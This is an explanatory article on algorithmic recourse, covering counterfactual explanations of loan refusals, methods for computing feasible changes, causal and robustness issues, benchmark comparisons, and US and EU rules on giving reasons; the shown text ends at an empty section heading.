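# Algorithmic recourse as a test of whether AI explanations are usable

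## What is algorithmic recourse?

Algorithmic recourse is a change a person could make that would turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. In the standard example, a computer model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what would get her approved next time. The same need arises wherever models screen job applicants, price insurance or allocate public services. Research on the subject dates from the late 2010s. Recourse also offers a practical way to judge explanations of AI decisions in general, because an explanation can be true without helping a person work out what to do next.

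### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with a simple rule. Income and savings are in units of $10,000, and missed payments are those of the past year:

score = 2 × income + 3 × savings − 4 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant earns $40,000, has $10,000 in savings and has missed two payments. Her score is 8 + 3 − 8 = 3, so the lender refuses her. The *decision boundary* is the line between inputs a model accepts and inputs it rejects. Here it is at a score of 10, and she is seven points short of it.

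The lender could send her a list of factors: missed payments, low savings and low income. It could send a fluent paragraph, of the kind a language model easily produces, thanking her for her interest and saying that, on a balanced view of her repayment history and reserves, credit is unavailable at this time. Or it could send one sentence: "With no missed payments you would have scored 11."

Only the sentence about the score of 11 contains anything she can check. The list gives no amounts, so she might save another $10,000, reapply with a score of 6, and be refused again. The paragraph would fit almost any scoring rule, including rules unrelated to repayment history.

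Even the checkable sentence is not quite advice, because she cannot undo her missed payments. She can, however, pay every bill on time until both have dropped out of the twelve-month window, keep her income and savings where they are, and reapply. The sentence is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The recourse is the year of on-time payments. Raising her income to $75,000 would also work, as would adding about $23,400 to her savings, or getting down to one missed payment while doubling her savings to $20,000.

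### From counterfactuals to recourse

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain a model's decisions to the people affected. Lawyers were arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation. One obstacle was that a modern model can have millions of interacting variables, which are nearly impossible to explain to a layperson. Wachter and colleagues instead described only how the model's output depends on facts about the person. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they earned £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, an idea they based on the "closest possible world" in analytic philosophy.

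They saw guidance about the future as one use of such statements, but noted that the advice holds only if the model stays the same, either because its setting changes little or because the lender keeps it fixed for that applicant. A lender could also promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. They objected that the 2017 method could suggest changes people can't make, and that a usable change might exist even when the method didn't find one. Their own method, for linear models like the invented lender's, searches only among feasible changes and either finds the easiest or proves that there is none. It produces a list of options called a flipset. In their hypothetical case, a rejected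 borrower could cut her credit cards from five to three, or her debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

They also pointed out that a model everyone can read may still offer no recourse. It may use features that nobody can change, such as age, or require an unrealistically large change. Suppose the invented lender published its rule but approved only scores of 20 and up. After a spotless year, the applicant would still need another $45,000 of income, more than double what she earns now.

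*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) objected that raw counterfactuals do not help a person act, which Wachter and colleagues had wanted explanations to do. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguished asking what profile would have earned the loan from asking what actions would have led to that profile. For the invented applicant, the profile is a clean record and the action is a year of paying on time. Identifying the right actions requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model, because changes have side effects. For instance, a better-paid job may raise her savings, but moving to another city for it may drain them.

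Researchers differ on whether to distinguish "algorithmic recourse" from "counterfactual explanation". Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, separate the two and regard counterfactual explanations that ignore cause and effect as mainly a tool for auditing models. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, use the terms interchangeably. The loan example favours separating them, since telling an applicant "no missed payments" is different from telling them "a year of paying on time".

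### Why people might be owed recourse

The fullest moral argument for recourse, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020), starts from how people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the rest of the plan fails too. They can still carry it out only if they know what would get them a different decision.

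People can make long-term plans only if they can count on being able to reverse decisions that go against them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that some goods matter because they provide their benefits across many possible circumstances. A good friend, for example, favours you even when things go badly. Recourse is similarly a standing power to get harmful decisions reversed, so one lucky reversal does not amount to recourse. They also offer a Kantian argument for readers who would rather ground ethics in dignity than in consequences. On this view, dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, and that capacity requires rules that a person can understand and respond to.

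This is a strong case for dependable information. It is weaker on who should have to change, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano grant that the people who need recourse most may have the least time and money to use it. They reply that people with lawyers and connections already have recourse, so the question is how to distribute it. Nobody can plan around advice that lapses halfway through, so they also propose that advice either hold indefinitely or carry an expiry date. The institution would have to honour the advice until then even if the model had changed, which lenders may not like.

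### Understanding, contesting, changing

Wachter and colleagues proposed that explanations should help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what could change it in future. A single counterfactual can serve all three purposes, but often does not.

They generated counterfactuals for a model that scored law students using college grades, entrance-test results and race. For one black student, the smallest change that would have produced an average score was having a somewhat higher test result and being white. This is worthless as advice, but it is just what someone contesting the score would want, because it shows that the model depends on race.

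Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, distinguish understanding a decision from being able to change it, using the example of a 65-year-old whose loan application is rejected. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. If age weighed most in the decision, the counterfactual about age explains the refusal but gives the applicant nothing to act on, while the one about debt and income gives them something to act on but hides the main reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think understanding should come first, partly because advice about debt shifts attention from the bank's conduct to the borrower's. Their example shows that advice cannot replace reasons, but not the reverse, and the applicant could fairly ask for both.

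Contesting a decision is different again. Suppose the invented applicant had paid both bills on time and the lender's records are wrong. She doesn't need to change anything herself; she needs the lender to correct her file, which would give her a score of 11. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this appeal. They want every notice to tell applicants to have the record corrected if they already fit the profile it describes, and to give the date by which to make the changes if they don't.

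### Lists of factors and fluent paragraphs

The list of factors usually comes from *feature attribution*, which measures how much each input contributed to a particular decision. Contributions are measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which factors appear most important. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns $70,000, has $20,000 saved and missed one payment, for a score of 16. The refused applicant scores 13 points lower, with income accounting for 6 of those points, missed payments for 4 and savings for 3. Low income is the largest factor, but a clean payment record alone would get her approved, while income alone would have to rise by $35,000. If the baseline is instead someone with no income, no savings and no missed payments, her missed payments are the only factor that counts against her.

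With a linear rule, she at least knows that more income always helps. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for richer models such as neural networks, a family of popular methods, including the widely used SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at whether raising or lowering a feature would help. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of a given kind, so it does not mean that every attribution is misleading, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding what you want to know, then running the model many times on changed inputs to find out.

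In a related result, *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that no attribution method can, for every model, both point people towards a better outcome and give nearly identical people nearly identical explanations. For example, if a model approves people at both ends of a scale and rejects those in the middle, rejected people near the bottom should move down and those near the top should move up. Somewhere in between, two nearly identical people must get opposite advice.

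In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often explanations of lending decisions give applicants what they call "reasons without recourse". They trained a simple model on home-equity credit data and gave each rejected applicant a list of up to four top factors. For 77.3% of the lists produced with SHAP, the applicant could not have won approval by changing any one of the listed factors. With LIME, another common method, the figure was 92.7%. Part of this is due to the model, under which only 41% of rejected applicants could have won approval by changing a single factor and 22.2% could not have won it by any means. An ideal list would have named a useful factor for all of that 41%, but SHAP's lists did so for only 22.7% of rejected applicants.

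A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. If the lender replaced its scoring rule with a language model and asked the model to justify the refusal, the justification would be a self-explanation.

Such texts raise the question of *faithfulness*, or how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. A paragraph about repayment history is unfaithful if the applicant's postcode determined the decision. One way to test an explanation is *simulatability*, or how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's answers on related inputs. The sentence about scoring 11 is true but performs only modestly on this test, because an observer couldn't tell from it that one missed payment would have scored 7 and brought another refusal. Recourse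 demands less than full simulatability, because it needs a correct prediction for only one related input, the applicant as she will be after the change.

### A standard for usable explanations

The following standard combines four requirements that researchers mostly study a few at a time, and no single paper sets it out. The proposed change should flip the decision when someone runs the model again (*validity*). The person should be able to make the change (*actionability*), and it should be no larger than the flip requires (*minimality*). The advice should also still work if the model, the data or the way the person carries it out changes somewhat (*robustness*). Budde and colleagues list similar requirements, but they assume a fixed model and add that the resulting profile should resemble those of real people (*plausibility*). Plausibility overlaps with actionability, since few people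 can reach a profile that nobody has.

Two of these requirements depend on the person. Budde and colleagues point out that a change open to most applicants may be closed to a particular one, and that some of the changes open to her will be much harder than others. These differences also make minimality hard to judge. The scoring rule doesn't determine whether paying bills on time for a year is a smaller change than getting a $35,000 raise, and Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues against assuming one universal measure of effort.

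Minimality and robustness also conflict. With one missed payment and $20,000 in savings, the invented applicant scores exactly 10, the minimum for approval. But saving takes time, and if the lender raises the threshold to 10.5 in the meantime, she will still be rejected. The clean record scores 11, so it would still pass. Ganesh and colleagues describe the same risk for a borrower who needs months to raise a credit score by 50 points while the lender updates its model.

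Whoever issues the advice is responsible for meeting two further requirements, because the applicant cannot check them. One is that the advice should not depend on an arbitrary choice of model. It can when several models are about equally accurate but decide individual cases differently, which is called *model multiplicity*. Another rule might predict repayment just as well while putting less weight on missed payments and more on savings. Under that rule, a year without missed payments could fail to get her the loan. She would never know that the lender had chosen between the two rules arbitrarily.

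The advice should also lead to *improvement*, a change that raises both the score and the true outcome, such as the ability to repay. *Gaming* changes what the model measures without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. If the applicant borrows $23,400 from her brother, keeps it in her savings account for the week of the application and then returns it, her score rises from 3 to just over 10. The change is valid, and it is actionable if her brother is willing to lend the money, but it makes her no better able to repay the loan.

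## How is recourse computed?

Computing recourse means finding the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved, which is an optimisation problem. Researchers have published dozens of methods, which differ mostly in the changes they allow and how they measure "smallest".

### Searching for the nearest approved profile

When a computer trains a model, it holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs match the known answers. Wachter and colleagues turned this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data until the output matches the desired one. The search minimises

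λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant as she is now, x′ is an altered version of her, and f is the model. The altered applicant's score is f(x′), and the target score is y′, which is 10 for the invented lender. The squared term penalizes missing the target. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between x and x′, and including it keeps the change small.

λ (lambda) sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. Suppose the search can change only her missed payments, and each one counts as one unit of distance. The best total then comes at a score of 8.75 when λ is 0.1, about 9.88 when λ is 1, and about 9.99 when λ is 10. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. A score of 9.99 would still get her refused, so a lender using this method would have to set the target slightly above 10.

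The example also shows two problems. A score of 9.99 corresponds to about a quarter of a missed payment, which nobody can have. And because the penalty is squared, it penalizes a score of 11 as much as a score of 9, which pushes the search away from the clean record she could achieve. Wachter and colleagues met the first problem in their law-school model, where the search gave students fractional and even negative values for race. They reran the search once for each permitted value and kept the closest result. The second problem disappears if the search only has to flip the decision, as in most later formulations.

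For a neural network, the search moves in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the total. The software that trains the network can also run this search. But the steps can end at a local minimum, where every small step makes the total worse even though a better answer lies further away. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from several random points and keep the best result. If every run fails, there may be no change that works, or the search may have missed one.

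### Choosing from a menu of permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues avoid that uncertainty by listing the permitted actions first. For each feature that a person can change, someone writes a menu of possible changes. Income might go up in steps of $1,000, and missed payments might fall by one or two. Features that nobody can change have no menu. The computer then solves an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

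minimise the sum of c_jk × v_jk

subject to: the sum of w_j × a_j is at least the applicant's shortfall

The letter j stands for a feature and k for an entry on that feature's menu. The variable v_jk is 1 if the plan includes that entry and 0 if it does not, and c_jk is the entry's cost. The resulting change to the feature is a_j, and the feature's weight in the model is w_j. A further constraint allows only one entry per feature. For the invented applicant, the main constraint is that 2 × (change in income) + 3 × (change in savings) − 4 × (change in missed payments) must be at least 7.

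The cost of each change comes from a table prepared beforehand, so costs can follow any pattern, including one where the second $10,000 is much harder to save than the first. Users can also add logical rules, such as allowing a change to only one of two related features. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver needed less than a tenth of a second per person.

If no permitted action works, the solver proves it. Suppose the lender counted missed payments over an applicant's whole life, and this applicant could add at most $10,000 to her income and $10,000 to her savings. Her best possible score would be 10 + 6 − 8 = 8, and the solver would certify that she has no recourse. Step-by-step search can't prove that no action works, so it can't reliably identify people without recourse.

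A proof that someone has no recourse covers only the changes the method is allowed to consider. If the method caps raises at $10,000, someone who could get a much better-paid job will wrongly appear to have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, since unrealistic changes will then get a very high cost score. The set of allowed changes can also be too broad. On one lending dataset, their options for a 28-year-old included falling 60 to 89 days behind on a payment, which this person had never done. The model scored applicants higher for such late payments, and the set of allowed changes did not exclude them.

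The guarantee also depends on the model being linear. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear approximation around the applicant and running the programme on that. This may find a usable change, but it cannot prove that none exists. Solvers for logical formulas offer similar guarantees for some non-linear models. However, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recourse Bench*, a comparison of 27 recourse methods, that the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially on large datasets or deep networks.

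### What counts as a small change

The invented applicant could get approved with $35,000 more income, about $23,400 more savings, or a year without missed payments. Ranking these options requires a *cost function*, a formula for how much effort each change takes.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the result depends on this choice. They first measured distance by squaring the change in each feature and adding the squares. By this measure, for one law student with a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-test score of 18.3, the nearest profile with an average predicted result had a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. Grades run over a much narrower range than test scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a small distance.

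They settled on a different distance:

d(x, x′) = the sum over all features of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the *median absolute deviation* of feature k, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary widely on that feature. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the advice easier to explain. With this distance, the same student's grades stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

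Suppose the invented lender's applicants have a median absolute deviation of $12,500 in income, $8,000 in savings and one missed payment. Clearing both missed payments is then a distance of 2 units, the extra income is 2.8 and the extra savings about 2.9, so the advice is to pay on time. If applicants' incomes varied twice as much, the raise would be only 1.4 units and would become the advice, even though she and the scoring rule hadn't changed. The formula also fails if more than half of applicants have no missed payments, because it would then divide by a deviation of zero.

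Ustun and colleagues measure effort in percentiles, meaning a person's rank among the people the model will judge. One of their cost functions counts only the largest percentile shift in any feature. If the easiest action that works scores 0.25 on this function, every action that works moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Suppose $35,000 more income would move the applicant up 35 percentiles and $23,400 more savings would move her up 40, both at a steady rate, while removing even one missed payment would move her up 30. The easiest plan by this measure combines income and savings, moving her up about 19 percentiles in each.

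The table shows how the advice changes with the measure of effort.

| Measure of effort | Cheapest change that works | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, in the scoring rule's own units | One fewer missed payment, $4,700 more income and $6,900 more savings | 10.01 |
| Distance divided by median absolute deviation | No missed payments | 11 |
| The same, if applicants' incomes varied twice as much | $35,000 more income | 10 |
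| Largest percentile shift | $18,700 more income and $10,900 more savings | 10.01 |
| Dollars, leaving missed payments alone | $23,400 more savings | 10.02 |

For lists of options, Ustun and colleagues use another cost function, which treats each step as harder the higher a person already ranks. It is based on the proportion by which the share of people above them shrinks. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves that share, from 10% to 5%, while going from the 50th to the 55th only reduces it from 50% to 45%. The function therefore rates the first move as between six and seven times as hard as the second. This is plausible for income, but it is an assumption about effort that nobody derived from watching people try to make such changes.

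Percentile costs are more convincing for comparing models. Using data on 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a standard training setting that controls how many features a model uses. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39. In a second experiment, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data. The median young adult then had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. A lender that checked only accuracy could easily miss these differences.

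None of these formulas accounts for what the applicant finds hard. If she can save $500 a month and expects no raise, saving enough would take nearly four years, and getting a clean record would take at most one. If she already has a job offer at $75,000, raising her income is easiest. Beretta built an interactive tool called Feature Space Navigator that has no built-in cost function. Users change features themselves and see how the decision changes. This lets the applicant judge for herself which changes are hard, but she also has to search for the options, and with many features she could miss a good one.

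### Several options, and realistic ones

Another way to handle unknown preferences is to offer several options. This also helps when the nearest counterfactual changes only facts the person can't alter. Wachter and colleagues' random restarts produce alternatives as a by-product, since different runs can end at different counterfactuals. Ustun and colleagues generate them systematically by finding the easiest action, forbidding that combination of features, and solving again until they have enough options or none are left. One person refused credit could have paid $790 towards the latest bill instead of nothing, or had a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one. Paying $515 and having a zero balance in two months would also have worked.

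Methods that offer several options must trade off how much the options differ from each other against how close they are to the applicant. Ahmed and colleagues used four methods to generate up to five options per applicant on German credit data. With a neural network as the model, the methods DiCE and Diverse Dist. both returned only valid, distinct options, but DiCE took 438 seconds and Diverse Dist. took just over one. The options from Diverse Dist. were about a fifth as far from the applicant as those from DiCE, but only about a quarter as far from each other.

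Many methods also keep the proposed profile close to real data. The reason is clearest with images, where researchers who study *adversarial perturbations* look for the smallest change to a picture that makes a model label it differently. This is mathematically the same as looking for the nearest counterfactual. The resulting picture often looks unchanged to a person but gets an entirely different label. Wachter and colleagues took this as a warning that a counterfactual must be possible as well as near. In their diabetes example, they kept each variable within the range seen in the data.

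Limits on single variables still allow impossible combinations, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of work experience. Some methods therefore search the records of real people for a path from the applicant to someone the model approved. Others train a second model to compress realistic profiles into a few numbers, search those numbers, and translate the result back into a profile. Ahmed and colleagues note that the first approach depends on having plenty of varied data, and the second on the quality of the compression. Both also reflect past patterns in the data. If few people with the applicant's background have ever been approved, a realistic profile that would be approved may be very different from hers.

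### Actions with side effects

The methods described so far treat an applicant's details as if each could change without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues knew this and defended it. They argued that one use of counterfactuals is to check a file for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry doesn't usually cause a mistake in another. They also thought it would be extremely hard for companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. This defence is reasonable for checking files but not for giving advice, because acting to change one detail can change others too.

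*Algorithmic Recourse* treats an action as an intervention in a *structural causal model*. Such a model has one equation for each feature, which computes the feature from its direct causes plus a background factor that stands for everything else. Suppose each extra $10,000 of income adds $2,000 to the invented applicant's savings:

savings = 0.2 × income + background factor

The method has three steps:

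1. Infer the background factors from what is known about her. Her savings of $10,000 are $2,000 more than 20% of her income, so her background factor is $2,000.
2. Intervene by setting a feature to a new value, whatever would normally have determined it. Here, set her income to $67,000.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Her savings become 20% of $67,000 plus $2,000, or $15,400, and her score becomes 13.4 + 4.62 − 8 = 10.02.

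Each extra $10,000 of income adds 2 points directly and another 0.6 through savings, so a raise of about $27,000 is enough. The scoring rule alone implies a raise of $35,000.

In the paper's example, an applicant has a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000. If a higher salary doesn't change the balance, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because the balance then rises to $28,000. On the paper's measure, that raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

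Side effects can also work against the applicant. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that looks at the gap between income and spending. If an applicant's spending rises by half of any extra income, the raise needed is twice as large as it seems. If spending rises by the full amount, no raise will be enough. Advice that ignored this would fail even though the model had not changed. More generally, *Algorithmic Recourse* states that a person who makes only the changes in a nearest counterfactual is certain to end up with the intended profile only if those changes affect no other feature.

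Causal models also distinguish features that people can change only indirectly, such as credit score, from those that can't change, such as race, while a simple menu lumps them together. A credit score changes when a person's savings or income do, so advice can rely on that change. Some actions add to what a person already does instead of replacing it. Someone who borrows from family to raise a bank balance can keep saving from their salary, so advice shouldn't assume they stop.

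To estimate the benefit, the paper used German credit data. The model classed a 32-year-old man as risky when he applied for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The method that ignored causes advised him to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months, and this counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, the advice that ignored causes took on average 39% more effort under one model and 65% more under another. But these effort estimates come from the same causal model that produced the advice, and its equations came from fitting straight lines to the data. The results show how much effort people would save if that causal model were right, but nobody followed the advice to check whether it was.

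Getting the causal model right is the hard part. The method requires knowing which features affect which, and the exact equation for each effect. The equations must also make it possible to work backwards from a person's features to their background factors, and no hidden cause may influence two features. If a supportive family helps people both to earn more and to save more, for instance, estimates from the data will overstate how much a raise adds to savings.

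More data can't always determine which causal model is correct, as Plečko and colleagues show with two invented models. In both, an action raises the average score from 0 to 1. In the first, everyone stays as far above or below average as before, so a person who starts at 0.5 ends at 1.5. In the second, everyone's position relative to the average reverses, so the same person ends at 0.5. If that person needs a score of 1, the action succeeds only under the first model. Every survey and experiment would give identical results under the two models, because the overall spread of scores is the same. Choosing between them therefore requires an assumption about how individuals behave.

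Most researchers have avoided these demands. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than 50 methods published up to 2020 and found that the vast majority computed the profile a person should have had, not the actions that would lead to it.

### A second application is not a replay

Plečko and colleagues object to the first of the three causal steps. Inferring an applicant's background factors and then keeping them fixed shows whether her past application would have been approved if she had earned more. But she will apply again months later, when some of those factors will have changed.

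Their example is a student who fails an exam without having gone to office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is the same on both attempts, but sleep and stress change. They therefore split a person's background factors into a fixed part, which carries over to the next attempt, and a variable part, which is redrawn at random.

This can change the answer a great deal. In one version of the example, the student scored 0, needs 1 to pass, and would gain exactly one point from office hours. Going to office hours guarantees a pass if everything else stays fixed, but the chance of passing is one half if sleep and stress are drawn again. The student might also pass without going to office hours, so a success after following advice doesn't prove that the advice caused it.

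The same applies to the invented loan. With an income of $67,000 the applicant scores 10.02, but only if her savings come out exactly as the equation predicts. If a car repair leaves her $500 short, she loses 0.15 points and the lender refuses her again. An optimiser makes this problem worse because it selects the easiest change that just reaches the approval threshold. Plečko and colleagues instead look for the easiest action that succeeds with at least a chosen probability. For this applicant, that would usually mean aiming for a raise of more than $27,000.

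Computing that probability requires knowing how much of a person's luck carries over after they act. Plečko and colleagues compare a person's rank among similar people before the action with their rank among similar people afterwards. A single number, τ (tau), describes how closely the two ranks are linked. When τ is 1, the ranks are identical, which gives the same answer as the earlier causal methods. When τ is 0, the old rank doesn't help predict the new one. Ordinary data on applicants can't reveal τ, because each person appears only once. A lender could try a range of values and see how much the advice changes, or collect what Plečko and colleagues call *recourse data*, records of the same people before and after they acted.

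They also have to assume that the variable part comes from the same distribution both times. In their second version of the exam, students are more stressed and sleep worse before a retake. The average score among students who go to office hours then falls from 1 to −1, and data from the first exam could not be used to predict this drop. Recourse data could reveal such a shift, and Plečko and colleagues offer a method for learning from these data when it occurs. But approved applicants have no reason to act, so the data would cover only people who had been refused.

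Their objection seems right for any advice that takes months to carry out. But a lender using their method could tell the applicant only that a raise would probably work. The lender could remove that uncertainty with a binding promise, but not with better mathematics.

Beretta points out that causal methods usually treat side effects as immediate. But the invented applicant would not have an extra $5,400 in savings on the day of her raise, and if she reapplied that week, her score would be 8.4. Beretta's method adds the time that changes take to the cost of an action, and Beretta warns that ignoring time can worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups.

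### Reproducing and comparing the methods

Ahmed and colleagues put 27 methods into one software framework and checked whether each did what its original paper reported. They had usable original code and data for 18. For two, they had the data but wrote their own code, and for the other seven they had neither. Wachter and colleagues' method is one of those seven, so Ahmed and colleagues confirmed only that its mechanism works on a small artificial problem.

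For 15 methods they could compare their own figures with published ones, counting a match when the two were within 15% of each other. Adding up their logs gives 517 matches out of 725, or 71%. The results varied widely between methods. One matched on all 32 figures and another on 57 of 58, but a third matched on only 57 of 132. Every claim they tested held up in full for just three of the 27 methods. The other papers weren't necessarily wrong, since small differences in software or random numbers can shift results, but a published cost or success rate for a recourse method is only a rough guide.

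They then ran the methods on four datasets and four kinds of model, in about 200 combinations, with at most 50 refused cases in each. No method was best at everything. The table shows some of the results on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about reoffending. The favourable decision here is a prediction that someone will not reoffend. Validity is the share of people for whom the method found a change that flipped the decision.

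| Method | Validity, linear model | Validity, neural network | Features changed, neural network | Seconds, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 100% | 74% | 1.0 | 40 |
| ArgEnsemble | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 1.2 | 255 |
| ROAR | 100% | 88% | 7.0 | 28 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 38% | 3.5 | 0.5 |

All five methods succeeded for everyone with the linear model, but with a small neural network three of them failed for some people and another, LARR, failed for everyone. Success on a simple model is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a complex one. ROAR, which is designed to give advice that stays valid when the model changes, recommended changing all seven features, which few people could do.

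In this benchmark, Wachter and colleagues' method had one of the shortest average distances on the neural network, about a third of ArgEnsemble's. But the averages cover only the people for whom a method succeeded, so a method that fails on the hard cases will look better on distance than one that solves them. Ahmed and colleagues also used each method's published settings where they could, so tuning might change the ranking.

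A high validity score doesn't show that anyone could follow the advice. In the COMPAS tests, Ahmed and colleagues fixed age group, race and sex but let the methods alter a person's criminal history. A method could therefore get a perfect score by recommending fewer past offences. The benchmark does not yet include methods that use causal models, but Ahmed and colleagues plan to add them.

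## Do legally required reasons tell people what to change?

A lender could use any of these methods to tell a refused applicant what change would get her approved, but neither US credit law nor EU law clearly requires this. Lenders must give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons often leave out the change that would work or suggest one that wouldn't.

### What American lenders must send

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders who refuse credit to give specific reasons, which they do in a letter called an *adverse action notice*. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that consumer education was one of the act's main purposes. Its drafters wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit status fell short.

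The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the rules for these notices in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must give reasons that accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it must include every principal reason. It may choose how many to give, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The invented lender could therefore comply by listing "income, missed payments, savings", with no amounts.

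The CFPB also lets the lender pick the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. When the invented applicant is compared with the lender's average applicant, income is the main reason. But suppose people who only just pass earn $50,000, have $15,000 saved and missed one payment, for a score of 10.5. Compared with them, she loses 4 points on missed payments, 2 on income and 1.5 on savings, so missed payments are the main reason. Barocas and colleagues note that neither method measures the applicant's distance from the decision boundary. Both identify her worst deficiencies, which may not be the ones she could most easily fix.

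Lenders that use complex models may not know which factors led to a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that these lenders must still give specific reasons. The agency's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't match the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were only advice to the authorities that enforce the law, and Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons, still stands. The regulation leads to much the same conclusions, but lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement that using a complex model doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons.

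Regulation B has changed in other ways since then. In its *CFPB Rule Summaries*, NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, lists an amending rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit about equal access to credit. Two organisations filed it on 29 October over the removal or narrowing of three of the regulation's protections.

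Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). This will help people whose records are wrong, but seeing accurate records won't tell an applicant what to change.

### What European law adds

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different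 data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, much like those Wachter and colleagues had proposed for the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The invented lender could not comply by sending the applicant its formula, but "with no missed payments you would have scored 11" is the kind of statement the court described. The word "could" allows other kinds of explanation, though, and the court's stated aim was to let people understand and challenge decisions. It did not require the explanation to name changes the person can make. Telling an older applicant that a younger one would have been approved would also fit the court's wording.

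Companies can't avoid the duty just by calling their model a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The right covers decisions that are based on certain systems the Act lists as high-risk and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. Like an American notice, an account of the "main elements" could list factors without giving amounts.

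Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that an amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, and another law firm, Cooley, includes credit among the affected uses. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, while Article 86 is in chapter IX, so its date did not change. But the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. It is therefore open to argument whether a refused borrower can already use that right.

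### How attribution scores become reasons

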